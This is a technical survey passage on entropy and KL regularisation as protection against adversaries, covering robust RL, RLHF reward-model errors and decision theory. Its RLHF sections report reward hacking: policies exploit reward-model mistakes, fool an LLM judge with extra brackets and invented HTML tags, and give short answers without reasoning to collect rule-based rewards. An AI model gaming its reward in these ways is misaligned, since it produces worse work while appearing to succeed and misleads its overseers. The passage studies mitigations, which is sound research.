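Ashlag and colleagues prove that entropy regularisation can reduce CVaR by any amount, at any temperature. In their construction, the agent chooses between a safe action and a risky one with almost the same average reward. Suppose the safe action gives a reward of 10, while the risky one gives −90 a quarter of the time and 43.2 otherwise, for an average of 9.9. An agent that maximises expected reward takes the safe action, so its CVaR (here, its average reward over the worst 10% of cases) is 10. At τ = 1, an entropy-regularised agent takes the risky action 47.5% of the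 time. It therefore receives −90 in 11.9% of cases, so its CVaR is −90.

Increasing the possible loss and gain can widen the gap in CVaR without changing the policy. If the possible loss is 9,990 and the possible gain is 3,343.2, the average is still 9.9, but the gap grows from 100 to 10,000.

Entropy can also improve CVaR. If the original gamble's average rises slightly to 10.1, the agent without entropy always gambles, and its average over the worst 20% of cases is −90. The entropy-regularised agent gambles 52.5% of the time, which raises that worst-case average to −55.6. The entropy term does not depend on the spread of outcomes, so whether it reduces or increases risk depends on which action has the slightly higher average.

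### Spreading visits over states

An agent with high policy entropy may still keep to a single route, which an obstacle can block. Ashlag and colleagues prove a lower bound for state entropy under changed dynamics. Let d(s) be the share of time the agent spends in state s in training, d′(s) its share under the altered dynamics, and S the number of states. If

τ log[(1/S) Σ (d(s)/d′(s))^(1/τ)] ≤ ε

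then the average reward under the altered dynamics is at least

exp(E[log r] + τ(H(d) − log S) − ε)

Unlike Eysenbach and Levine's robust set, this one includes the training dynamics even when ε is zero. Adding policy entropy with the same weight gives the same set but a weaker bound. Ashlag and colleagues do not claim the bound is tight, and they found that policy entropy often helps in practice.

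A small example shows how loose it can be. Suppose two states give rewards of 2 and 1 per step, with τ = 1 and ε = 0. One policy spends 90% of its time in the better state, and another splits its time evenly.

| Share of time in better state | Shares the adversary can produce | Reward in training | True worst case | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% to 90% | 1.90 | 1.50 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 50% only | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.41 |

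The bound is higher for the even split, although both policies have the same true worst case and the other policy earns more in training. Maximising a lower bound can therefore select a policy that is no safer and has a lower ordinary reward.

Ashlag and colleagues also compared the regularisers experimentally. They trained agents to cross an empty eight-by-eight grid in MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. For each regulariser, they used the highest weight that reduced performance on the original task by less than 5%. They then changed the grid in three ways and ran 200 test episodes for each of 25 training runs.

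When a large wall blocked part of the grid, the agents with state entropy did much better than those with only policy entropy or no regulariser. When seven blocks were scattered at random, both forms of entropy helped, policy entropy slightly more. When the goal moved to a random square, both helped again, but state entropy helped more.

The results were similar for the robot that pushes a puck. With blocks between the puck and the goal, agents trained with state entropy succeeded substantially more often than those trained with policy entropy. Eysenbach and Levine's agents often got past blocks using policy entropy alone, but those experiments used a different learning algorithm and placed the blocks elsewhere. The benefit of policy entropy against an obstacle evidently depends on details like these.

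The state-entropy agents also had some policy entropy, because training was unstable without it. To separate the two effects, Ashlag and colleagues trained one such policy for two million more steps with state entropy alone. Its policy entropy fell sharply, but the policy remained about as robust, which suggests that the protection came mainly from state entropy.

These successes don't support the lower bound. If a wall covers squares that the agent used to visit, d′ is zero there and the ratio d/d′ is infinite, so no finite budget includes the change. The agents coped because they had learned several routes and the wall left some of them open. Nobody compared the agents with the policy that has the best worst case over all wall positions, so the tests don't show that they were minimax optimal.

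The benefit also depends on how many episodes, or rollouts, the algorithm uses for each estimate of state entropy, partly because state entropy is hard to estimate when there are many state variables. With n rollouts and D state variables, the standard estimator's error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/D), while errors in estimated returns and policy entropy shrink in proportion to n^(−1/2). Halving the error in state entropy therefore takes four times as many rollouts with two variables and 1,024 times as many with ten. In the puck task, the researchers avoided much of this problem by measuring only the puck's two coordinates.

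The other reason is that the agent may have no incentive to vary its route. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between two routes visits only one of them in any single rollout. If the algorithm estimates entropy from one rollout at a time, it does not reward this variety, and the agent can do better by always taking the longest route to the goal.

In the puck task, Ashlag and colleagues varied the number of rollouts per estimate while holding the total at 32 per training batch. With four rollouts per estimate, state entropy no longer had a clear advantage over policy entropy. They suggest that state entropy can even do worse, but the results they report overlap too much to support this. Performance on the original task hardly changed, so a designer would notice the problem only by testing on altered environments.

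### Safety margins and precise control

*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of robustness that needs no adversary. If only k actions in a state are safe, a safe policy's entropy there is at most log k. An agent with an entropy bonus therefore prefers states with many safe actions, which tend to be far from danger. At τ = 1, the largest bonus a safe policy can earn per step is 0.288 higher in a state with four safe actions than in one with three.

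One test used a pendulum that the agent had to hold near a 40° lean, with a large penalty for falling past 90°. The motor was too weak to hold the pendulum at 40°. Agents trained at higher temperatures kept it closer to upright and withstood more random noise in their actions during testing. In Hopper, agents trained at higher temperatures also tolerated more noise, but they moved more slowly, and some agents stood still.

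During these tests, the agents always took their policy's most probable action, so their robustness came from where they had learned to go, not from the unpredictability that defeats the reward adversary. Massiani and colleagues distinguish their result from Eysenbach and Levine's because theirs concerns avoiding failure rather than keeping a high return. Their result also requires the penalty for failure to grow with the temperature, since the entropy bonus outweighs any fixed penalty when the temperature is high enough. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* also involves no adversary. It relates tolerance of noisy observations to the size of a network's weights and to how sensitive the policy is to small changes in them.

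Entropy can be harmful where only a narrow range of actions avoids failure. In Zhang and colleagues' quadrotor task, soft actor-critic learned to fly in a simplified simulation but, unlike PPO, always failed when it had to control all four rotors separately. Soft actor-critic failed to learn under the dynamics it was trained on, so the result does not directly measure robustness to changed dynamics.

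Their theorem shows how to add intermediate states to any decision process with continuous actions so that the best ordinary policy stays the same but the optimal entropy-regularised policy earns as little as the worst policy in the original process. If a robust set includes the training dynamics, a policy's worst-case return over the set cannot exceed its ordinary return under those dynamics. So when training uses a process modified this way, the entropy-regularised policy can't be the minimax choice if another policy guarantees a return above that low level across the set.

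### Adding an explicit adversary

Researchers who want robustness to dynamics can keep the entropy term and add an adversary separately. Mai and Jaillet (2021), in *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes*, start from the observation that entropy-regularised policies are sensitive to errors in the transition probabilities. When the adversary can choose the dynamics of each state and action separately, their recursion is

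V(s) = τ log Σ exp((r(s, a) + γ min over P′ of E[V(s′)])/τ)

The minimum protects against changed dynamics, and the log-sum-exp still produces a softmax policy. In the earlier choice between a sure 4 and a bet that pays 10 or 0 at even odds, an agent with entropy alone at τ = 1 takes the bet 73.1% of the time. If the adversary can lower the chance of winning to 0.3, the bet is worth 3 and the agent takes it only 26.9% of the time. Mai and Jaillet prove that iterating the recursion converges to a unique solution, and they show that computing the robust policy takes only modestly more work than solving the ordinary entropy-regularised problem.

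Recent work still makes the adversary explicit. In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) train a network to steer simulated episodes towards bad outcomes within a divergence limit. They also train the agent on a collection of possible dynamics, using exponential weights to favour those that are worst for the current policy. These weights apply to models of the world, much as in multiplier preferences. They report that the method outperforms existing robust methods, including on dynamics outside the training range.

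## What a KL penalty assumes about errors in a learned reward

Language models trained on human preferences usually optimise a proxy reward. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then maximises the reward model's score minus a KL penalty for diverging from the model it started from. The language model can exploit the reward model's mistakes, scoring higher while its responses get worse, which researchers call reward hacking or over-optimisation. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), the main purpose of the KL penalty is to limit the damage from such mistakes. Whether it can do so depends on how the mistakes are distributed.

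### A guarantee for the true reward

Let Δ(a) be the proxy reward of response a minus its true reward. The true reward is then a perturbed version of the proxy, as in the reward game, although nobody chose the perturbation to hurt the agent. The variational formula behind the softmax policy limits the average error of any policy π:

Σ π(a) Δ(a) ≤ τ KL(π‖π0) + τ log E_π0[exp(Δ/τ)]

Here E_π0 is an average over the reference policy's responses. Subtracting both sides from the expected proxy reward gives

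expected true reward ≥ expected proxy reward − τ KL(π‖π0) − τ log E_π0[exp(Δ/τ)]

The first two terms on the right make up the training objective. The last term is at most zero exactly when Δ is in the robust set of the KL penalty. If the reward model is imperfect but its errors average zero under the reference policy, Δ is always outside this set, because the exponential is convex and any variation in Δ makes the last term positive. The regularised value alone is therefore not a safe estimate of the true reward.

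Suppose the proxy gives two actions rewards of 2 and 1, but the true rewards are 1 and 2. With τ = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the softmax policy has a regularised value of 1.620 but a true expected reward of 1.269. The errors (proxy minus true reward) are +1 and −1, so the last term of the bound is 0.434, and the guaranteed true expected reward is 1.620 − 0.434 = 1.186.

Interpreting a KL penalty as protection against reward errors means assuming a bound on the exponential moment E_π0[exp(Δ/τ)]. Large overestimates of the reward dominate this average, and underestimates add little to it.

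### Matching the temperature to the error

The guarantee is simplest for sub-Gaussian errors, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. An error with mean zero and scale σ is sub-Gaussian if E_π0[exp(λΔ)] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ. The last term is then at most σ²/(2τ). For a policy with divergence K from the reference, the true reward falls short of the proxy by at most

τK + σ²/(2τ)

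The best temperature is τ = σ/√(2K), which reduces the sum to σ√(2K). With σ = 1 and K = 2 nats:

| τ | τK | σ²/(2τ) | Largest possible shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.25 | 4.25 |

This calculation holds the policy fixed. The bound is valid at every temperature, so an analyst may use a different τ from the one used in training. Changing the training temperature also changes the divergence.

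Suppose the reference policy's proxy scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Training at temperature τ then gives K = s²/(2τ²) and raises the average proxy score by s²/τ, or s√(2K). The true reward improves by at least (s − σ)√(2K). If σ is smaller than s, this lower bound keeps growing as τ falls. If σ is larger, the bound is negative at every temperature. A moderate τ is not best in either case, so an argument for a moderate penalty has to assume that the scores or errors have a distribution of a different shape.

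Rare mistakes can make the exponential moment large when τ is small. Suppose a reward model is right about all but one in a million of the reference policy's responses, and overrates the exceptions by 1. The last term of the guarantee is 0.002 at τ = 0.1 but 0.309 at τ = 0.05. In general, an error of size b with reference probability p becomes a problem when τ falls below about b/log(1/p), which is 0.072 here. A designer who tests the reward model on 10,000 of the reference policy's responses has a 99% chance of seeing none of these mistakes, so the exponential moment can be large even when measured accuracy is high.

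### Heavy-tailed errors

If the errors in the learned reward have a heavy-tailed distribution, the guarantee gives no finite bound at any temperature τ. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) for every positive t, and this makes the exponential moment infinite at every τ.

Kwa and colleagues consider a proxy reward that is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean. They prove that, for any reward level and any positive KL limit, some policy has an expected proxy reward above that level and a KL divergence below that limit. The problem is therefore more than a weakness of the bound. Their result covers language models that write one token at a time. When the heavy tail comes from the errors and the true reward is light-tailed, the true reward of such policies approaches a level no higher than the reference policy's.

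Their proof makes extreme scores slightly more common. For a small example, suppose a reward model overrates some responses by 1,000, others by 100,000, others by 10 million, and so on, and the reference policy produces an error of size t with probability 1/t³. A policy can pick just one of these groups and raise its probability to 10/t:

| Overrating t | Reference probability | New probability | Average overrating | KL divergence |
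|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻² | 10 | 0.151 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10 | 0.0024 |
| 10 million | 10⁻²¹ | 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 0.00003 |

The proxy reward rises by about 10 in each case, while the KL penalty falls to nearly zero. If the overrated responses are otherwise ordinary, the true reward does not rise. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, an average overrating of 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

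Training may not find these policies. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would grow together, which might still improve the true reward. They also point out that a bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed case. But a bound gives little protection by itself. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, an error with mean zero has a scale of at most 1. If nothing else is known about the error, the guarantee is √(2K), which exceeds the whole range of the reward once K passes 0.5 nats.

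A KL penalty works better when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(true reward/τ) and exp(Δ/τ), and under independence the second factor does not affect the distribution of true rewards. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the expected true reward grows without limit as τ goes to zero, provided the true reward has no upper bound. But the tail has to be thinner than their definition of light-tailed requires. If errors are exponentially distributed with mean 1, the expected value of exp(Δ/τ) is infinite for every τ up to 1.

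Whether the error is independent of the true reward matters as much as the error's tail. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, true rewards have a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exactly right unless the true reward lies between −1 and 1, where the error is normal with mean zero and variance 4. At τ = 0.1, a policy trained on an accurate reward would get an average true reward of 10, but the policy trained on this proxy gets 0.89, because the highest scores go to mediocre responses, where the errors are. As τ falls further, the average tends to 1. Kwa and colleagues use the example for a different rule, which keeps only responses with high scores. They give the limit as 0, but it is 1 under that rule too.

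They also tested the tails of two openly available reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat scores that looked roughly normal. They then searched for token sequences with extreme scores and found none that would let a policy gain much reward with little divergence. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02, with a divergence of 13.35 nats. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but sampling provides little information about very rare responses, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

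### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the expense of human judges, they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or gold, reward. They used that model to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy models on the labels, and optimised language models against the proxies.

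Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the gold reward followed

d(α − β log d)

under reinforcement learning. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. When they instead generated n responses and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gold reward followed d(α − βd). They chose this second formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

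If the errors were normal and independent of the true reward, the gold reward would keep rising in proportion to d. In the experiments it rose and then fell, so the errors must have had heavier tails or depended on the true reward. Kwa and colleagues think dependence is more likely, because they found light tails in other reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

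Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, not on the penalty's weight, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold reward. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

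A limit on KL divergence can prevent over-optimisation by keeping the policy close to the initial policy, but it doesn't steer the policy towards responses that the reward model scores accurately.

### Penalising the χ² divergence

A different penalty can replace the exponential moment with an ordinary variance. Define

χ²(π‖π0) = Σ π0(a) (π(a)/π0(a) − 1)²

If the error has mean zero and standard deviation σ under the reference policy, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the average error under π to at most σ√χ². This holds for any error with finite variance, including some heavy-tailed ones. In the heavy-tailed example, σ is 0.032, and χ² rises from 100,000 in the first row to a billion in the third while the KL divergence goes to zero. The χ² guarantee therefore subtracts at least 10 from the proxy reward in every row, which is enough to cancel the false gain.

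The matching adversary can choose any error with mean zero and standard deviation up to σ under the reference policy. Its most damaging error is proportional to π(a)/π0(a) − 1. The KL adversary's most damaging error grows only with the logarithm of π(a)/π0(a), so it penalises a policy much less for making very rare responses common.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes that the proxy has a correlation ρ with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Designers may find this assumption easier to judge. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys when people drive normally. But a policy trained to raise average speed blocked the motorway's on-ramps, which let the main traffic flow freely and left other cars waiting indefinitely.

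Measure each reward's improvement over the base policy in units of that reward's own standard deviation, and let G be the improvement in the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the true reward improves by at least

(G − √((1 − ρ²)χ²))/ρ

where χ² compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action. The adversary can choose any true reward with the stated correlation. For ρ = 0.8, χ² = 1 and G = 1, the bound is 0.5. The actual improvement in this case is always 0.8, because a policy can reach G = 1 at χ² = 1 only by shifting probability in exact proportion to the proxy, and the uncorrelated part of the true reward then averages out.

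In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, a larger reward model again provided the true reward. Training without a penalty reduced the base policy's score from 16.37 to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and training with a χ² penalty raised it to 16.94. The 0.13 difference between the penalties is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.27 for the KL penalty. They also used the true reward to pick the best weight for each penalty, which a designer normally couldn't do.

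Results in their other environments suggest that what a penalty measures can matter more than the choice of divergence. When controlling a simulated patient's blood glucose, the base policy scored −72.6. Penalties on action probabilities gave −73.4 with KL and −74.8 with χ², while penalties on visits to states and actions gave −48.9 and −47.6, respectively. Small changes in each insulin dose can eventually take the patient far from the usual glucose levels, but this drift barely increases a penalty on action probabilities. For a language model that gives one response per prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

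### Preference training with a χ² term

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies the χ² divergence to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the closed-form KL solution to train a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper keeps the KL penalty and adds half the χ² divergence with the same weight, so the algorithm uses π/π0 + log(π/π0) in place of log(π/π0). This gives the adversary more options, since it can add any change allowed by the χ² penalty to any change allowed by the KL penalty.

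One of their examples shows the benefit of the combined penalty. The reference policy gives a safe response worth 0.5 half the time. Two rare responses, each with probability 0.005, are worth 1 and 0, and all the others are worth 0. A dataset of 100 comparisons has about a 13% chance of containing neither rare response, and the reward model may then swap their rewards. If it does, the KL-regularised policy at τ = 0.1 gives the worthless rare response 59.6% of the time and has an expected reward of 0.20, below the reference policy's 0.255. With the combined penalty, the policy gives that response only 2.9% of the time and has an expected reward of 0.47. Raising τ helps the KL policy, but only up to about 0.42.

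They then trained a language model with a billion parameters to summarise posts from Reddit. GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline:

| τ | Passes through the data | Wins with χ² and KL | Wins with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting (first row), the difference is within the margin of error. The χ² term helped when training was longer or the penalty weaker, partly because the combined penalty is stronger at the same τ. The results therefore show that the combined penalty is less sensitive to poor settings, but not that it greatly improves on well-tuned DPO.

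### KL penalties in current training

Recent evidence depends heavily on where the reward comes from. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained two small models on school mathematics problems. One reward came from a fixed rule that checked the answer and its format. The other came from a language model acting as judge, which saw the correct answer and scored the response from 1 to 5. The table gives the true accuracy after training:

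| Reward | Model parameters | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The rule-based reward had little error to guard against, so the KL penalty only held the smaller model back. When the judge provided the reward, the larger model's accuracy collapsed without a penalty. Ackermann and colleagues found that unpenalised models fooled the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags.

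The gradient penalty did best throughout. It subtracts γ times the squared norm of the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the policy's parameters. To a first approximation, this is equivalent to letting an adversary shift those parameters by δ to lower the reward, subject to a penalty of ‖δ‖²/(4γ). The method therefore favours policies whose reward stays high under small changes to the policy. Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacking often relies on sharp peaks in the proxy, but they acknowledge that the method could favour a broad region where the proxy is wrong.

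Other results are consistent with the difference between rule-based and judge-based rewards. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports that removing the KL penalty from training on tasks with checkable answers raised a model's average accuracy only from 53.4% to 54.0%. Ackermann and colleagues note that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for such tasks, while the Kimi team kept it for stability.

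Models can still exploit a rule used as a reward. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that models trained with a weak KL penalty tended to give short answers, sometimes with no reasoning, that still earned a reward. Giving more weight to the required format also countered this.

A KL penalty does not always stop a model from exploiting a judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested KL weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with a judge that does not reason before scoring. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight. The calculation for rare mistakes gives a possible reason: at τ = 0.1, the penalty keeps the policy from exploiting an overrating of 1 only if the reference policy produces such overrated responses less than about once in 22,000. Larger or more common mistakes need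 a higher τ.

Raising τ can also undo useful learning. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty already suppressed reward hacking. Increasing the KL weight to 0.3 removed this benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Pulling a policy towards its starting point helps only if the starting point is better than the policy that training would otherwise produce.

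### Adversaries that attack the reward model

A KL penalty treats two equally unusual responses alike, even if the reward model is confident about one and unsure about the other. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, address this by having the reward model give each response a distribution of possible rewards. They then apply multiplier preferences to that distribution, with τ as the adversary's price for distorting it, so the response's effective reward is

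−τ log E[exp(−r/τ)]

For a normal distribution, the effective reward equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 2 and the other two score it at −2. The average is 1.2, but the effective reward is −0.46 at τ = 1 and −1.60 at τ = 0.25. The formula for normal distributions would give −3.92 at τ = 0.25, which is below even the lowest score. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) takes a simpler approach and subtracts a multiple of the model's estimated uncertainty. This is equivalent to letting the adversary lower each score by up to that amount.

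Hahami and colleagues use the same τ for this adversary and for the policy's KL penalty, which they describe as a simplification. Raising τ keeps the policy closer to the reference but also weakens the adversary, so a designer who loses confidence in the reward model may want to raise the policy's temperature and lower the adversary's. Because the adversary changes each response's reward separately, randomising has no benefit against it, and any randomness in the policy still comes from the KL penalty.

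Other methods let the adversary alter the reward model itself. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the adversary looks for a reward model that still fits the human comparisons but scores the current policy poorly relative to a reference. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the adversary can make limited changes to the reward model's final layer. If such a change could move a response from above average to below average, training no longer reinforces that response. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) instead reweights the training examples, and reports improvements at some levels of robustness but not all.

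These adversaries can be more precise than the one implied by a KL penalty, but they depend on estimates of the reward model's uncertainty. If all ten reward models overrate a response by the same amount, they give it the same score, and the adversary of Hahami and colleagues leaves that score unchanged. A KL penalty still discourages the policy from making the response more common, because the penalty depends on the reference policy and not on those uncertainty estimates.

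## Whether the duality justifies using an entropy term

Anyone who trains with a KL penalty can describe it afterwards as protection against an adversary, but that description alone is not a reason to use the penalty. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the maxmin rule from axioms about preferences, so anyone who accepts the axioms has to accept the rule. The duality behind regularised policies instead starts with a penalty and derives a set of rewards from it, whether or not anyone finds that set plausible.

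### An adversary for every convex penalty

The derivation that Brekelmans and colleagues use works for any convex penalty, sensible or not, that is well behaved at its boundary. Suppose a superstitious designer dislikes the better of two actions, whose rewards are 2 and 1, and subtracts 1.5 times the probability of taking it from the agent's objective. This penalty is linear, hence convex, and it makes the agent always take the other action. The implied adversary can lower the better action's reward by up to 1.5 but cannot lower the other's. Over that robust set the agent is guaranteed 1, and no policy guarantees more. The set even contains the nominal reward, unlike the set for a plain entropy bonus.

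KL penalties have the same problem with their reference policies, since each reference leads to a policy that is the best defence against its own adversary. At τ = 1, a reference that takes the better action 10% of the time leads to a policy that takes it 23.2% of the time, and a reference that takes it 90% of the time leads to a policy that takes it 96.1% of the time.

The mere existence of an adversary therefore can't favour one convex regulariser over another. A defender of the robust reading can reply that designers should look at the set itself. If tests had shown that the nominal reward might be up to 1.5 too high for the better action, and only for that action, the superstitious penalty would be a sound precaution. Brekelmans and colleagues make this check easier by plotting the sets for different penalties, temperatures and reference policies.

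The check can also give a reason not to use the KL penalty. Suppose a courier can take either of two roads, worth 2 and 1 to her, and thieves learn how often she uses each. By moving people between the roads, they can lower the better road's value by up to 1, which raises the other's by the same amount. Using each road half the time guarantees her 1.5, the softmax policy at τ = 1 guarantees 1.269, and always taking the better road guarantees 1. If the thieves can shift at most 0.4, always taking the better road is best, with a guarantee of 1.6 against 1.546 for the softmax policy. The softmax probabilities suit an adversary whose exchange rate between actions worsens exponentially, whereas the thieves' rate is always one for one.

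### One policy, many adversaries

An observer who sees an agent take the better action 73.1% of the time cannot tell what it is guarding against. Four of the robust sets discussed so far lead to that policy, if their sizes are chosen to fit:

| Robust set | Worst-case change to the rewards 2 and 1 | Guaranteed reward | Better action's probability if its reward rises to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty to uniform policy, τ = 1 | −0.380, +0.620 | 1.620 | 88.1% |
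| Entropy bonus, τ = 1 | +0.313, +1.313 | 2.313 | 88.1% |
| α-divergence with α = 2, τ = 1.082 | −0.384, +0.616 | 1.616 | 96.2% |
| Ball of radius 1.686 | −1.582, −0.582 | 0.418 | 100% |

In *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015) study an agent that picks probabilities π(a) to maximise expected utility minus the sum of c(π(a)) over actions, where c is convex. They prove that this agent makes the same choices as one who fears that Nature will tamper with its utilities. Nature adds ε(a) to the utility of each action and incurs a penalty φ(ε(a)), which is larger for smaller additions. Every c has a matching φ, and vice versa.

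For the entropy bonus, c(p) is τ p log p and φ(ε) is τ exp(−ε/τ), so Nature does best by adding −τ log π(a). In the example it adds 0.313 and 1.313, as in the second row of the table. If c(p) is −τ log p instead, Nature adds τ/π(a).

Choices from many different menus can narrow down the shape of c, as the last column of the table suggests, but they do not show why the agent has that c. Fudenberg and colleagues note that the same model can also describe a wish to avoid regret or the effort of carrying out a choice precisely, and Gumbel noise produces the same choices as the entropy term. Evidence of deliberate randomising does not settle why the agent has that c either. Fudenberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which 29% of subjects chose to flip a costly coin, but *Deliberately Stochastic* (2018) describes people who like mixing equally good options even when they know all the odds.

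The entropy bonus and the KL penalty to a uniform policy give identical choices from every menu. They differ in how the agent ranks the menus themselves, and Fudenberg and colleagues note that this ranking cannot be inferred from ordinary choice data. Suppose an exact copy of the worse action could be added to the menu. At τ = 1, an agent with the entropy bonus would give up to 0.238 to get the copy, while an agent with the KL penalty would give up to 0.167 to avoid it.

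An observer may not be able to tell a cautious agent from one that maximises expected utility. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, shows that anyone who follows Wald's approach to statistical decisions, including his minimax rule, always chooses as if maximising expected utility under some belief. For example, an agent that believed both actions were worth 1.620 would be indifferent between them, so it could follow the softmax policy and take the first 73.1% of the time without having any reason to prefer that frequency.

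A designer knows which objective she wrote down, so she doesn't have to infer it. But because of non-identifiability, the softmax-like behaviour of people or successful agents gives her no grounds for thinking that they are guarding against errors in the reward.

### What the adversary knows when it moves

Uncertainty about rewards does not by itself favour a random policy. If an agent has a prior over reward functions and no chance to learn, its expected reward is

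E[Σ π(a) r(a)] = Σ π(a) E[r(a)]

A Bayesian agent maximises its expected reward by always taking the action with the highest mean reward. Take the earlier example in which the rewards are either 2 and 1 or 0 and 2, and suppose that both pairs are equally likely. The means are 1 and 1.5, so the agent should always take the second action. The policy with the best worst case, which takes the first action a third of the time, earns 1.333 on average, 0.167 less than always taking the second action. That policy would be optimal for the Bayesian agent only if the first pair had probability 2/3.

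The chance to learn doesn't make randomisation necessary. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis note that for any prior over decision processes, some deterministic policy is optimal, provided it can depend on what the agent has seen. An agent following such a policy explores when exploring is worthwhile, without randomising. An agent that only wants to hedge can alternate between actions on a fixed schedule.

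Randomising improves the guarantee when an adversary can anticipate the policy but not the action drawn from it. In the game that Grünwald and Dawid study, both sides move at once and Nature takes no account of the chosen act. With rewards of 2 and 1, a uniform reference policy and τ = 1, the timing matters as follows:

| How Δ is set | Agent's best policy | Value |
|---|---|---|
| By chance, averaging zero for each action | Always the better action | 2.000 on average |
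| By an adversary, and the agent sees Δ before acting | Whichever action is then better | 1.620 |
| By an adversary who knows the policy | Softmax | 1.620 |
| By an adversary who knows the action | Always the better action | 1.307 |

A burglar who studies a guard's habits fits the third row. The errors in a learned reward usually don't, because they exist before the policy does and nobody chose them in response to it. Training can make fixed errors look like responses to the policy, because it favours actions that the reward model overrates. But a Bayesian would correct for that by pulling high scores down towards the average, and would then still take the single action with the highest corrected score.

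### Raiffa's coin

Economists have argued since 1961 about whether a coin toss can protect someone from unknown odds. Ellsberg had described people who avoid such odds, and Howard Raiffa replied that they could remove the problem by randomising. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, tested his reply with two urns. One held 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and the other held 100 balls, each green or yellow, in unknown proportion. Subjects could bet on white, green or yellow, and many chose white, which wins 49% of the time. Raiffa's hedge is to toss a fair coin and bet on green on heads and yellow on tails, which wins 50% of the time whatever the second urn contains.

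A softmax policy hedges in the same way, with unknown rewards in place of the unknown urn. Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, objects that Raiffa assumes one way of looking at the toss. The coin gives an even chance of winning whatever the colour of the ball, but once it has landed, the bettor is left with a bet on one colour at unknown odds. Saito regards both views as legitimate. In his model, a number δ between 0 and 1 measures how far the agent believes that randomising removes the uncertainty. The value of a mixture is δ times the worst case of the whole mixture, plus 1 − δ times the average of the worst cases of its parts.

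This formula has a neat consequence for the reward game. With a uniform reference policy over n actions, the worst case of the whole mixture is the KL-regularised objective, and the worst case of any single action is its reward minus τ log n. The agent therefore maximises

Σ π(a) r(a) − δτ KL(π‖π0) − (1 − δ) τ log n

The last term is constant, so doubt about the coin lowers the temperature from τ to δτ. At τ = 1 and δ = 0.5, the agent takes the better action 88.1% of the time instead of 73.1%. If δ is 0, it never randomises, however large its robust set. This adds to the identification problem, because an agent with τ = 1 and full faith in randomising (δ = 1) behaves exactly like one with τ = 2 and δ = 0.5.

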